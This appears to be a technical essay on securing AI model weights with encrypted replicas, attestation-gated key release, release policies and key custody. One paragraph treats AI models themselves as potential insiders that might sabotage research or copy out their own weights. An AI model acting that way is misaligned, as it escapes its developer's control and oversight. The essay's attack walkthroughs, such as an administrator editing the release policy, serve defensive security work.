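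As with the drone strikes in the Gulf, more sites help only if the same attacker can't reach them. RAND reports that during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. An encrypted copy abroad would have survived, and soldiers who seized one in Myanmar could not have read it without the key.

Concentration also makes extortion easier. In 2017, attackers broke into nearly 23,000 databases that had been left open without a password and held the data for ransom. An attacker who gained control of a developer's only copy of its weights could demand a very large sum, because the developer would otherwise have to train the model again. A dormant encrypted replica that the attacker cannot reach removes that threat. It does not help if the attacker has plaintext weights and threatens to publish them, and every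 additional live site increases the risk of that kind of extortion.

A vault needs fewer trusted people than five sites do, so fewer employees could steal the weights. But one administrator with enough access could steal the only copy and then erase it. RAND explains that recruiters can hide whom they work for and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. They might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that his help would slow it down, which could persuade him to destroy weights he would never sell.

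Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, which stops a lone insider but not two who cooperate. They also count AI models as potential insiders, because a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. Their draft contains no measures specific to that danger, although many of its defences against states would also apply.

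Strict centralisation can also hinder the people who improve the model. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a number in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to give researchers restricted software interfaces that let them work with a model but not copy it. If those interfaces are too slow or limited, researchers have a reason to keep a "temporary" copy somewhere more convenient. That copy would create a way to obtain plaintext weights that the developer's security team doesn't know about.

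## Encrypting the copies

When training ends, the developer needs to encrypt the plaintext weights so that it can safely store them with any provider. A machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts them, so the people who run the machine see neither the weights nor the key.

### From plaintext to replicas

The protected machine first generates the data key, a random 256-bit number that will encrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's SL4 requirement as having this key "confidentially generated and stored within the TEE". Taken literally, this would make every replica depend on one machine, and a fire there would destroy the key. A design with several sites has to let the data key leave the machine, but only in encrypted form.

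The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key (AES-256), in a mode called GCM. AES turns the key and a counter into 16 random-looking bytes. The machine combines these with 16 bytes of weights, then adds one to the counter for the next 16. The counter has 32 bits, so it runs out after about 4.3 billion steps, or 64 GiB (69 gigabytes). If the machine kept going, the counter would start again and AES would produce the same random-looking bytes. Anyone with the two stretches of ciphertext could then combine them to cancel those bytes out, leaving the two stretches of weights mixed together but unencrypted.

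A terabyte therefore needs at least 15 separately encrypted chunks. Each chunk has its own nonce, a starting number that must never be used twice with the same key. Numbering the chunks in order is enough, as long as the developer generates a new data key for each version of the model.

GCM also calculates a 16-byte tag for each chunk from the key and the ciphertext. If somebody changes a single bit, the tag no longer matches and the machine rejects the chunk. Encryption with this check is called authenticated encryption. A machine shouldn't use any part of a chunk before checking its tag, which is a reason to make chunks much smaller than the limit. With 1-gigabyte chunks, a machine can check one while the next arrives, and it can fetch a damaged chunk again without reloading the rest. The thousand tags take up only 16 kilobytes.

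If each chunk carries its own nonce, it decrypts correctly anywhere in the file. A saboteur at a storage site could therefore swap two chunks or delete the last ten, and every remaining tag would still match. To prevent this, the protected machine writes a manifest listing the model's version, the number of chunks and a hash of each chunk in order. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and the software that loads the model checks the signature with the matching public key. This check also catches a sabotaged model encrypted with a stolen data key, because the thief could produce matching tags but couldn't sign the manifest.

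An outdated replica is harder to detect because its manifest carries the developer's real signature. Suppose the developer withdraws version 3 of a model because users can easily talk it into helping with weapons. An attacker could put version 3 back in storage with its valid manifest and old key. The loading machine needs to check another source, such as the key service, to confirm that version 4 is now the oldest it may run.

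The data key must remain available if the machine that made it is lost, so a hardware security module (HSM) wraps (encrypts) it with a root key held inside the HSM. The protected machine then erases its own unencrypted copy of the data key. The standard AES key-wrapping method turns the 32-byte key into 40 bytes, and even a slow HSM can easily process an input that small.

An ordinary storage server can copy the encrypted weights without holding any secrets, and can check the copies every week against the hashes in the manifest. Only a trial decryption, however, proves that the key still works. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a service in which the machine fetches the model as ciphertext and decrypts it only after passing attestation. The company that operates the hardware can prevent the service from starting but cannot read the weights.

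### One data key or one for each site

If the same data key encrypts all five replicas, they are identical files, and a site that loses its replica can copy any other. But if that key leaks, it opens all five. With a separate data key for each site, a leaked key opens only that site's replica, and the developer can tell which site a stolen replica came from because each replica is different.

Separate data keys offer no protection if one root key wraps them all and an attacker can use that root key. Using separate root keys avoids this problem but gives the attacker more keys to target.

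To replace a data key, the developer has to encrypt the weights again. One modern processor core encrypts a few gigabytes per second, so it finishes a terabyte within minutes. Sending a terabyte over a 10-gigabit line takes about 13 minutes, so sending five replicas one after another takes a little over an hour. Cloud providers typically charge less than $100 to send a terabyte out. The more serious drawback is that a machine has to hold the plaintext weights again while it encrypts them.

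Re-wrapping avoids that exposure. An HSM unwraps the 32-byte data key and wraps it under a new root key, while the ciphertext stays where it is. This lets the developer keep identical replicas but wrap their common data key separately for each site. The developer can then stop one site from starting the model by deleting that site's wrapping key, but anyone there who has already extracted the data key can still decrypt any replica with it.

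### Erasing a model by destroying its keys

A developer that retires a model will find it hard to be sure it has overwritten every replica, because cloud providers keep snapshots and some disks may be in a vault. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, every encrypted replica becomes useless at once, including any it has forgotten.

This works only if the developer can find all the keys. If a wrapped data key is stored next to each replica, deleting every wrapped key is as hard as deleting every replica. The developer has to destroy the root key instead, and any other model whose data key depends on that root key becomes unreadable too. Using a separate root key for each model avoids this problem. Destroying a root key by mistake would cause a permanent loss, so AWS's key service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting one, and customers can cancel during that time.

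A destroyed key can no longer leak. Suppose thieves took the ciphertext on the first day and the key has the 0.1% yearly risk assumed earlier. They would have a 1% chance of reading the model within ten years, or 0.3% if the developer destroyed the key after three years. Destroying the key does nothing against a thief who already has a copy of it, and live machines keep the plaintext in memory until somebody shuts them down.

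### Storing pieces instead of full copies

A developer can also survive the loss of a site without keeping a full copy anywhere. In 1989 Michael Rabin published a method called information dispersal, which turns a file into pieces so that any large enough group of them can restore it. If any three of five pieces are enough, each piece is a third the size of the file. The five pieces together take up about 1.67 times the size of the original, compared with 3 times for three full copies. Both arrangements survive the loss of any two sites.

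The method resembles drawing a curve through points. The computer takes three numbers from the file, say 2, 1 and 3, and uses them in the formula 2 + 1*x* + 3*x*². Setting *x* to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 6, 16, 32, 54 and 82, and each of the five sites stores one result. Only one formula of this kind fits any three of the results, so any three sites can recover 2, 1 and 3. The computer repeats this for each group of three numbers in the file, using a form of arithmetic in which the results don't grow.

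As before, the table assumes that each site has a 1% yearly risk of loss and a 2% yearly risk of theft, and that these risks are all independent.

| | Three full copies | Five pieces, any three suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a 1 TB file | 3 TB | 1.67 TB |
| Site losses it always survives | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly chance of losing the file | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Yearly chance that a thief can assemble the file | 5.9% | 0.008% |

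Dispersal carries about ten times the risk of loss of three full copies, because there are ten ways for three of five sites to fail. It protects much better against theft, because a thief has to rob three sites. It also saves storage, though only a few tens of dollars a month for finished weights. The saving is larger for training checkpoints. A developer that keeps 100 daily checkpoints of 14 TB each would need about 1,870 TB less than with three full copies, which saves roughly $40,000 a month.

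A standby site also starts more slowly. If it holds one piece, it has to fetch two more (667 gigabytes) before it can load the model. That takes about nine minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line and requires two other sites to be working, possibly during an outage.

Dispersal alone uses no key, so anyone with three pieces can rebuild the file, and even one piece reveals something about it. In the example, an attacker who steals the 6 stored at one site learns that the three secret numbers add up to 6. Most weights are close to zero, which helps the attacker guess what the piece doesn't reveal. Some versions of dispersal reveal more, because their first three pieces are unaltered thirds of the file. Secret sharing, a related method, reveals nothing until someone has enough pieces, but each piece is as large as the secret, so it suits a 32-byte key better than a terabyte of weights. A developer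 that wants dispersal should therefore encrypt the weights first and disperse the ciphertext.

### Ciphertext that a thief keeps

The main objection to spreading encrypted replicas is that it invites "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. The developer cannot strengthen the encryption on a file it no longer controls.

How long the encryption has to last depends on the secret. The NSA wants to keep some of its secrets for 75 years or more, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Most weights lose their value much sooner, since a thief who has to wait five years to decrypt them gets an outdated model. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is an exception, because the instructions it gives will still work when better models exist.

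A thief also has to move more data to steal ciphertext than plaintext. Thieves can compress plaintext weights by a factor of 16 or more because a model works without much of the detail in its weights. Ciphertext looks random and doesn't compress, so they have to move the full terabyte.

A thief who attacks AES-256 itself will probably fail. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys is hopeless, and quantum computers would not change that. Their best general method for searching keys, Grover's algorithm, reduces the work to about 2¹²⁸ steps, but these must run one after another, so splitting the search among many machines loses most of the advantage. Valsorda (2026) writes in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that breaking even a 128-bit key in about a decade would require a quantum circuit of 2¹⁰⁶ operations. He concludes that symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts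 and decrypts, needs no changes.

AI systems have started to find better attacks on AES, but only on weakened versions. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds and AES-256 in 14. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an AI model sped up the best attack of its type on a 7-round version of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts. Someone who stole a terabyte of encrypted weights would have only about 2³⁶ blocks of 16 bytes, and would not have chosen the text encrypted in them.

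### Why the wrapped key is more exposed

A root key can wrap the data key with AES-256, which makes the wrapping as strong as the encryption of the weights. Many systems instead use public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt with the public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. This lets a training site wrap a data key for an HSM on another continent without first sharing a secret with it.

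Public-key cryptography has a weakness because the public key determines the private key. It is safe only as long as nobody has a fast way to calculate the private key from the public one. For RSA, the older method, this means factoring a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Destroying the private key wouldn't help if a thief could calculate it again from the public key. AES doesn't have this weakness because it has no public key.

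As far as outsiders can tell, AI has weakened some of this cryptography without a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST selected to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

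An NSA advisory three days earlier gives the best clue to which algorithms are weak. It lists certain algorithms that operators should check their systems for. Valsorda (2026) infers from that list, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be safe for now. SMBlog also concludes that some curves have become too weak, and takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

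US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Valsorda suggests this could mean that the attack works but costs too much for most organisations. An AI developer would still have reason to worry in that case, because the states most likely to have stolen its ciphertext can also afford expensive attacks. They would need to break only one wrapped key to get a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

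ML-KEM is the post-quantum standard for this task. Two parties can use it to establish a secret key for wrapping. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight firms backed a faster move to the new standards, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose clouds hold many companies' keys.

ML-KEM has also attracted doubts. In November 2026, Anthropic shared with cryptographers a new quantum attack on lattices, the mathematical structures that ML-KEM uses. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the attack has an advantage only when one dimension of the lattice is extremely large, and that ML-KEM keeps that dimension small. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack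 to break the smallest version of ML-KEM.

CIRG, a group of cryptographers, nevertheless expects the attack to improve. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support and encourages hybrids, which combine methods so that an attacker has to break all of them. Those precautions may slow down a busy website, but they add little work for a developer who wraps a data key only once per replica. If every HSM already holds a suitable root key, the HSMs can wrap stored data keys with AES-256 instead of public-key cryptography.

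The data key also needs protection in transit. When a site starts the model, the key service sends it the data key over a network. Most connections without post-quantum protection rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, and Valsorda warns that attackers might be able to decrypt recordings of such connections much sooner than expected. Someone who had recorded the delivery of a data key and stolen a replica could then read the weights, however well the developer had wrapped the stored key.

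Signatures are easier to repair, because a forged signature is useful only while machines still accept it. The developer can re-sign its manifests with a post-quantum algorithm and set its machines to reject the old signatures. It cannot do the same for attestations, because their signing keys are built into the chips. Earlier in 2026, Valsorda had heard of no progress on post-quantum attestation.

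Re-wrapping a data key doesn't protect it if a thief has already copied the old wrapped key. Suppose a developer wrapped a data key with a 256-bit elliptic curve in 2025, and a thief copied both the encrypted replica and the wrapped key. In 2027 the developer re-wraps the same data key with ML-KEM and deletes the old version. The thief still has the old version, so if he breaks the curve in 2029, he can recover the data key and decrypt his replica and any other that still uses that key.

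Once a thief has both a replica and a weakly wrapped key, the developer cannot protect that copy. To protect the other replicas, the developer has to generate a new data key and encrypt the weights again with it. Storing wrapped keys away from the replicas beforehand forces a thief to break into two places, but it also gives the developer another set of files to back up.

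## Releasing the key only to a verified machine

A wrapped data key is useless until the key service unwraps it for a particular machine. The service decides which machines may have the key by checking each machine's attestation of what it is running. It can't rely on the operator's account, because the operator may be the attacker.

### The roles in an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for this exchange, set out in *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The machine that requests the key is the attester, and the information it sends about itself is evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved software. The relying party, here the key service, acts on the verifier's result. The chip maker is an endorser, which certifies that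 the signing key belongs to one of its genuine chips. One of the document's examples is protecting a machine-learning model. The device can already hold the encrypted model, and it receives the key after a successful attestation.

The machine can send its evidence to the key service, which has the verifier check it. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to an employer's background check. Alternatively, the machine can get a signed result from the verifier and show it to the key service, as a traveller shows a passport. It can show the same result to several key services, but the result may go out of date. If the developer withdraws a software version at noon, a machine whose result is valid until evening may still get the key that afternoon.

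Some developers use an outside verifier. The AI company Cohere relies on Intel's attestation service for its Model Vault Encrypted product, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. With an outside verifier, the cloud provider doesn't vouch for its own machines, but anyone who controls the verifier can get a machine approved that should be rejected. The key service can reduce this risk by first requiring an attestation from the verifier.

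### Measuring the software as it starts

The hardware needs a record of what the machine has loaded before it can sign a statement about the software. A measured boot creates this record by having each program measure, or hash, the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure the program that will run the model. A malicious bootloader can't alter its own measurement, because the earlier code recorded it before the bootloader ran.

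The measurements go into a register that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine loads a bootloader, a kernel and an inference program, which runs the model. The final value depends on all three and on their order, so changing one byte of the bootloader changes the result. A malicious program that starts later can add measurements but can't undo earlier ones, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash. Restarting the machine resets the register but also restarts the measuring. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that code.

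The developer must also decide how much software to put inside the protected area. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a small loader that decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server stays outside, where engineers can change it often without handling the plaintext. NVIDIA's reference architecture puts the whole model server inside a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a TEE. NVIDIA requires every component with access to plaintext weights to be inside.

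NVIDIA's approach works with standard model servers, but every update changes the measurement and needs a new approval. The protected area also contains far more code in which an attacker might find a flaw. Anthropic's loader rarely needs to change, but it has to accept new programs for the accelerator. It runs only those that a secure build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed the code. The server's signing key needs strong protection, because anyone who could use it could sign a program that exports the weights, without changing the loader or its measurement.

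### From the request to usable weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe much the same exchange. For a machine that needs to load an encrypted replica, it runs as follows:

1. The machine starts and records its measurements. Inside protected memory, it creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The machine asks for the data key, and the verifier or key service sends it a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
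3. The processor signs an attestation containing the measurements, the challenge and the temporary public key. The accelerators sign reports about their own state.
4. The verifier checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and makes sure that no maker has revoked them. It then compares the challenge and the measurements with the values it expects.
5. The key service applies the developer's release policy.
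6. If the machine qualifies, an HSM unwraps the data key with the root key. The key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine.
7. The machine recovers the data key with its temporary private key. It fetches the replica, then checks and decrypts it chunk by chunk in protected memory.

The challenge stops an attacker from recording an attestation and sending it again later, because the challenge will have changed by then. It doesn't stop a relay, in which an attacker forwards the current challenge to a genuine machine and passes off the resulting attestation as his own. The temporary key defeats this attack because the key service encrypts the data key so that only the genuine machine can decrypt it.

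On current Intel and AMD server processors, the attestation has room for only 64 bytes of extra data. The machine therefore includes a hash of the challenge and the temporary public key, and sends the public key itself alongside the attestation. Like other keys that protect the data key in transit, the temporary key should use a post-quantum method.

For a large model, the verifier also needs attestations from the accelerators. On NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), it checks an Intel processor's statement together with a GPU report, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A server with eight GPUs may therefore have to prove the state of nine chips. Putting the same challenge in every report doesn't prove that the chips are in the same server, because an attacker could forward the challenge to a GPU elsewhere. The verifier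 relies on the approved software to accept reports only from GPUs at the other end of that software's encrypted connections.

Some accelerators can't attest to their own state. The developer can still attach them to a protected processor, but the attestation then provides little evidence about the chip that holds most of the weights. Anthropic explored its separate loader because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. In the meantime, it planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

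### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip of a certain type started certain software, assuming nobody has stolen a chip's signing key. It doesn't prove that the software is secure. The approved inference program might have a function that exports the weights, or a bug that lets an attacker export them by sending a specially written request that runs his own code inside the program. The register would still hold the approved value after such an attack, because the machine took its measurements at startup.

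Settings can be as dangerous as code. An approved program might have a startup setting that makes it write its memory to a file after a crash, and that file could contain weights. The developer therefore has to include such settings in the measurement or remove them from the program.

An attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. An attacker can buy a server of the approved type and install the developer's software, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect to be readable by all parties. The server will then produce a valid attestation from the attacker's warehouse. There, the attacker can try physical attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers have given up resistance to these for speed. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about office networks, where a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same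 manufacturer.

The attestation also doesn't identify who controls the machine. Protected hardware is meant to preserve secrecy whoever that is, but under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, availability still depends on the operator.

### From reviewed source code to measured software

Reviewers check the source code for ways it could leak the weights, but the hardware measures the compiled program. If an attacker has compromised the build server, that program may contain code that no reviewer saw.

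A reproducible build closes this gap. Normally, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because the files include details such as the build time. Any difference produces a completely different hash. In a reproducible build, engineers remove these variations so that everyone who builds the same source gets identical bytes. An auditor can then build the program independently and compare its hash with the one in the release policy. If the build server has added anything, the hashes won't match.

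Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the build into three steps: compiling the program, packing it into a container with the other files it needs, and turning the container into an image that the protected hardware can start. Every step has to be reproducible, because the hardware measures the final image. If a reproducible build isn't possible, reviewers can use software to compare the compiled program with its source, but this relies more on their judgement.

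A matching hash doesn't help if both builders use the same compromised tools. At the 2016 Black Hat security conference, researchers showed that the tools for building protected programs on Intel's SGX hardware were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. If the developer and the auditor had both used the same compromised compiler, their builds could have matched and contained the same malicious code. The developer and auditor can reduce this risk by getting their tools separately and checking them against published hashes.

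Third-party code in the image is another problem, since few developers review every library they use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container and adding only what the program needs. This is much easier for a small loader than for a complete model server.

### Writing a release policy

The key service needs rules for deciding which verified machines get the key. Suppose a developer runs 40 servers at each of two live sites and keeps another 40 at a standby site. Its release policy could combine five conditions:

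| Condition | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code versions | A modified program that copies out the weights | Flaws in an approved version |
| Named chips | Approved software on a server the attacker bought | Tampering with a listed server |
| Named sites | A listed server that somebody has moved | Attacks inside an approved site |
| At most 80 live machines | Extra running copies that nobody has noticed | Theft from one of the 80 |
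| Expiry after one hour | Continued use after the developer withdraws permission | A compromised machine that ignores the deadline |

**Named chips.** The verifier can keep a list of individual chips' public keys instead of trusting everything a manufacturer makes. For a large fleet, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the owner certify its own devices, so that the verifier needs to trust only the owner's certificate. Either way, someone has to keep the records current. The 120 servers in the example would hold 960 GPUs, eight in each. If 5% failed every year, technicians would register a replacement about once a week, and each registration would give an insider a chance to add an attacker's chip.

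Because the attestation contains no location, the developer needs other evidence that a server is where it should be. It can record each chip's site on delivery and accept requests only through that site's private network connection. It can also time a reply from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the request must come from less than 100 kilometres away. The server would have to answer with a key it already holds, because signing a new attestation can take longer than a millisecond. Timing would reveal a server that thieves had moved abroad, but not one they had moved within the same city.

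A list of sites also lets the developer respond quickly to a seizure. If soldiers enter a data centre, the developer can remove it from the list, and no server there can load the weights after a restart. Servers still running keep the plaintext weights until their permission expires.

With a limit of 80 machines, the key service counts the permissions it has given out and refuses the 81st. An attacker who starts an extra machine when all the places are taken doesn't get the key. He might take a place while a legitimate server is restarting, but the key service will then refuse that server, which should alert the developer. The count is reliable only if an approved machine can't be cloned and its software can't pass the data key to another machine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that guarantees against cloning matter because they prevent covert copying of models.

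A limit of 80 can delay recovery. If one live site loses its network connection, its 40 servers may still be running with valid permissions, and the standby site can't start until those permissions expire. Raising the limit to 120 removes the delay but allows 40 unexplained copies on normal days. The developer could instead let two people raise the limit temporarily, as long as they can be reached in an emergency.

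A machine has to renew its permission before the hour is up, or else stop serving and erase the data key. It should also erase the weights, since it no longer needs the key once it has decrypted them. In many protected environments, the only clock is outside the protected area, so the operator could slow it down to extend the machine's permission. The program therefore needs a clock that the operator can't change, or regular signed messages from the key service.

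Short permissions let the developer shut down a site quickly, but they make live machines stop sooner during a key-service outage. With a one-hour limit, a machine that renews every ten minutes has at least 50 minutes left when the key service fails. A 24-hour limit would let most repairs finish before any machine had to stop, but soldiers who seized a data centre could keep its servers running for up to a day.

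### Old versions and debug modes

Every version in the release policy can be used to get the key until someone removes that version from the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call an attack through a flawed old version "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

The danger grows with the number of approved versions. Suppose a developer releases a version every week, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that the others don't share. If the developer never removes a version from the policy, the policy will list 52 after a year, and there is a 41% chance that at least one is vulnerable. With only two approved versions, the chance is 2%.

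A developer usually needs at least two approved versions at a time, because it updates servers gradually and may have to return to the old version if the new one fails. It can give each approval an end date so that a forgotten version drops out of the policy automatically. When it discovers a security flaw, it has to remove the affected version from the policy at once, which means it can no longer return to that version. Machines already running that version will keep the weights until they restart or their permissions expire.

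Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, needs the same care. NVIDIA's verifier rejects unexpected firmware and revoked certificates. When a chip maker fixes a flaw, the developer has to install the new firmware before the policy requires it, or its own servers won't be able to load the model. Until the policy requires the new firmware, an attacker can still use the old flaw.

Debug modes are a simpler way around the protection. They let engineers pause a program and inspect its memory, which the protected hardware is supposed to prevent. The hardware reports the mode in the attestation, and the key service has to refuse any machine in debug mode. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, the attestation for a program in debug mode contains zeros in place of the program's measurements.

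An engineer investigating a fault may want to add an exception to the policy for debug mode. Nitro Enclaves reports the same all-zero measurements for every program in debug mode, so the exception would also admit a program written by an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if weights can be decrypted in a debug enclave, they can probably be decrypted outside protected hardware too. Engineers can avoid the problem by debugging with random numbers instead of the real weights, since the program handles both in the same way.

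### An administrator who edits the policy

The release policy protects the weights only as well as the developer protects the policy. In the earlier example of a developer that keeps its encrypted replicas and its keys with the same cloud provider, an administrator, or a thief with the administrator's password, could proceed as follows:

1. He finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage and looks up which root key protects them.
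2. He adds a rule to the policy that lets his own account decrypt with that root key, without an attestation.
3. He sends the wrapped data key to the key service, which unwraps it and returns the 32 bytes.
4. He downloads a replica and decrypts it on an ordinary computer. Then he deletes the rule.

An administrator who can use the root key can steal the weights without breaking the encryption or taking the key out of the HSM. The theft doesn't involve a protected machine, so approved code, named chips and expiry times don't prevent it. A log may record every step, but the developer may read it too late to stop the theft.

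The earlier comparison of designs assumed a 0.1% yearly risk that someone would misuse the key. Suppose instead that three administrators can each edit the policy alone, and each account has a 0.5% yearly risk of compromise. The yearly risk of key misuse rises to about 1.5%, and the total risk of theft with two live sites rises from 4.1% to about 5.4%. If every edit needs approval from two of the three, an attacker has to compromise two accounts, which has a less than 0.01% chance of happening if the compromises are independent. But one malicious program on all three administrators' laptops would let an attacker get around this rule.

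The developer can also delay each policy change by a day and alert people who can cancel it. Delaying every change would be awkward in an emergency, so the developer might let a single person remove a version or site immediately but require a wait for anything that loosens the policy. Separating the accounts for storage and keys also helps, if no higher-level account can take over both. Each of these measures fails if an administrator can switch it off as easily as he can edit the policy.

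### Where to put the key service

The choice of who runs the key service determines whose administrators could do this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three placements:

| Placement | Who might bypass the attestation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The developer's cloud administrators and the provider | One company may hold both replicas and keys |
| The developer's own key service | The administrators of that service | The developer has to build and secure it |
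| A key service inside a TEE | Anyone who can get altered key-service code approved | The key has to survive a restart |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, because it may already be able to check attestations from the provider's own machines. But the provider has physical and network access to that service, so the developer has to trust the same company that the protected hardware is supposed to keep from seeing the weights. If one provider stored the replicas and another stored the keys, neither would have both.

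A developer that runs its own key service no longer depends on its cloud account, so an attacker who has only the cloud administrator's password can't edit the policy. But the developer's service also has a policy, and somebody has to be able to change it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic are too optimistic when they write that this approach eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. The developer also takes on work that cloud providers have already done. A mistake in checking signatures, for example, could let a malicious program pass as an approved one.

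A key service inside a TEE can keep its policy in the code that the hardware measures. If an administrator edits the policy, the measurement changes, and other machines can refuse to trust the altered service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this arrangement. However, the developer will eventually have to update the service, and the old version will have to transfer its root key to the new one. Whoever approves that transfer has the same power as an administrator who can edit the policy, unless the transfer requires approval from several people.

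Some protected environments have no permanent storage of their own, so the service may have to keep the key in encrypted memory and stay switched on. A developer using several sites could run a copy of the service at each one and let the copies exchange keys after checking one another's attestations.

Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by independent parties who check the code themselves. If a machine had to get a different part of the data key from each of two such servers, an administrator who edited one server's policy would not get the whole key. Both servers would then have to be working whenever a machine loaded the weights.

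For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. An attacker would then have little time to misuse the service. This suits a model that runs on a few machines and rarely restarts, but doesn't fit a policy that makes 80 machines renew their permission every hour.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

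The release policy becomes harder to manage when the model runs on someone else's machines. NVIDIA designed its reference architecture for cases where customers want to use a developer's model without sending their data out of their own buildings. The developer wants to keep the weights secret from the customer, who physically controls the servers.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for specifying the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a developer preview with a software kit and a public set of tests. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software and the required hardware evidence. Both the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign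 it.

The exchange follows the steps above, including the fresh challenge and the temporary key. The machine must renew its permission at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and erase its key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique warns that a change of state in the kit's Python code doesn't prove a production system has cleared its memory.

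Siddique ran the public example with two requests. The key service released a key for the approved software measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. This shows that the policy check works, but the example runs without protected hardware and uses made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests are similarly limited because they use artificial certificates and don't check GPU signatures. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is good evidence that its build is reproducible.

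The format makes the policy harder to edit. The key service records which manifest it is set to enforce, so a machine can't present a more permissive one, even with valid signatures. Adding a rule to the manifest also invalidates both signatures. An administrator could still try to change which manifest the key service accepts, or whose signatures it trusts, so those settings need the same protection as the policy. If a developer runs its own key service, it is both builder and custodian, and the two signatures add protection only if different people control the signing keys.

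## Holding the root key without losing it

Encryption reduces what the developer has to guard from a terabyte of weights to a 32-byte root key, but the developer still has to weigh the risk of losing the key against the risk of theft. If the only copy of the key is inside one HSM and that HSM fails, every replica of the weights becomes unreadable, however far apart the replicas are. Some HSMs erase their keys when anybody opens the casing, so a careless repair could destroy the only copy. A second HSM with the same key would prevent this loss but give thieves a second target.

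### Dividing the key

In *How to Make Replicated Data Secure* (1987), Maurice Herlihy and J. D. Tygar noted that storing data in several places helps it survive failures but makes it harder to protect, because every place has to be physically secure. They proposed encrypting the data, copying the ciphertext to every server and dividing the key among the servers, so that an intruder who controls fewer than a set number of them learns nothing. *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* later called this combination "the classic solution". In Herlihy and Tygar's scheme, the reader's computer puts the key together, and nobody checks what software that computer is running, which is the check that attestation adds.

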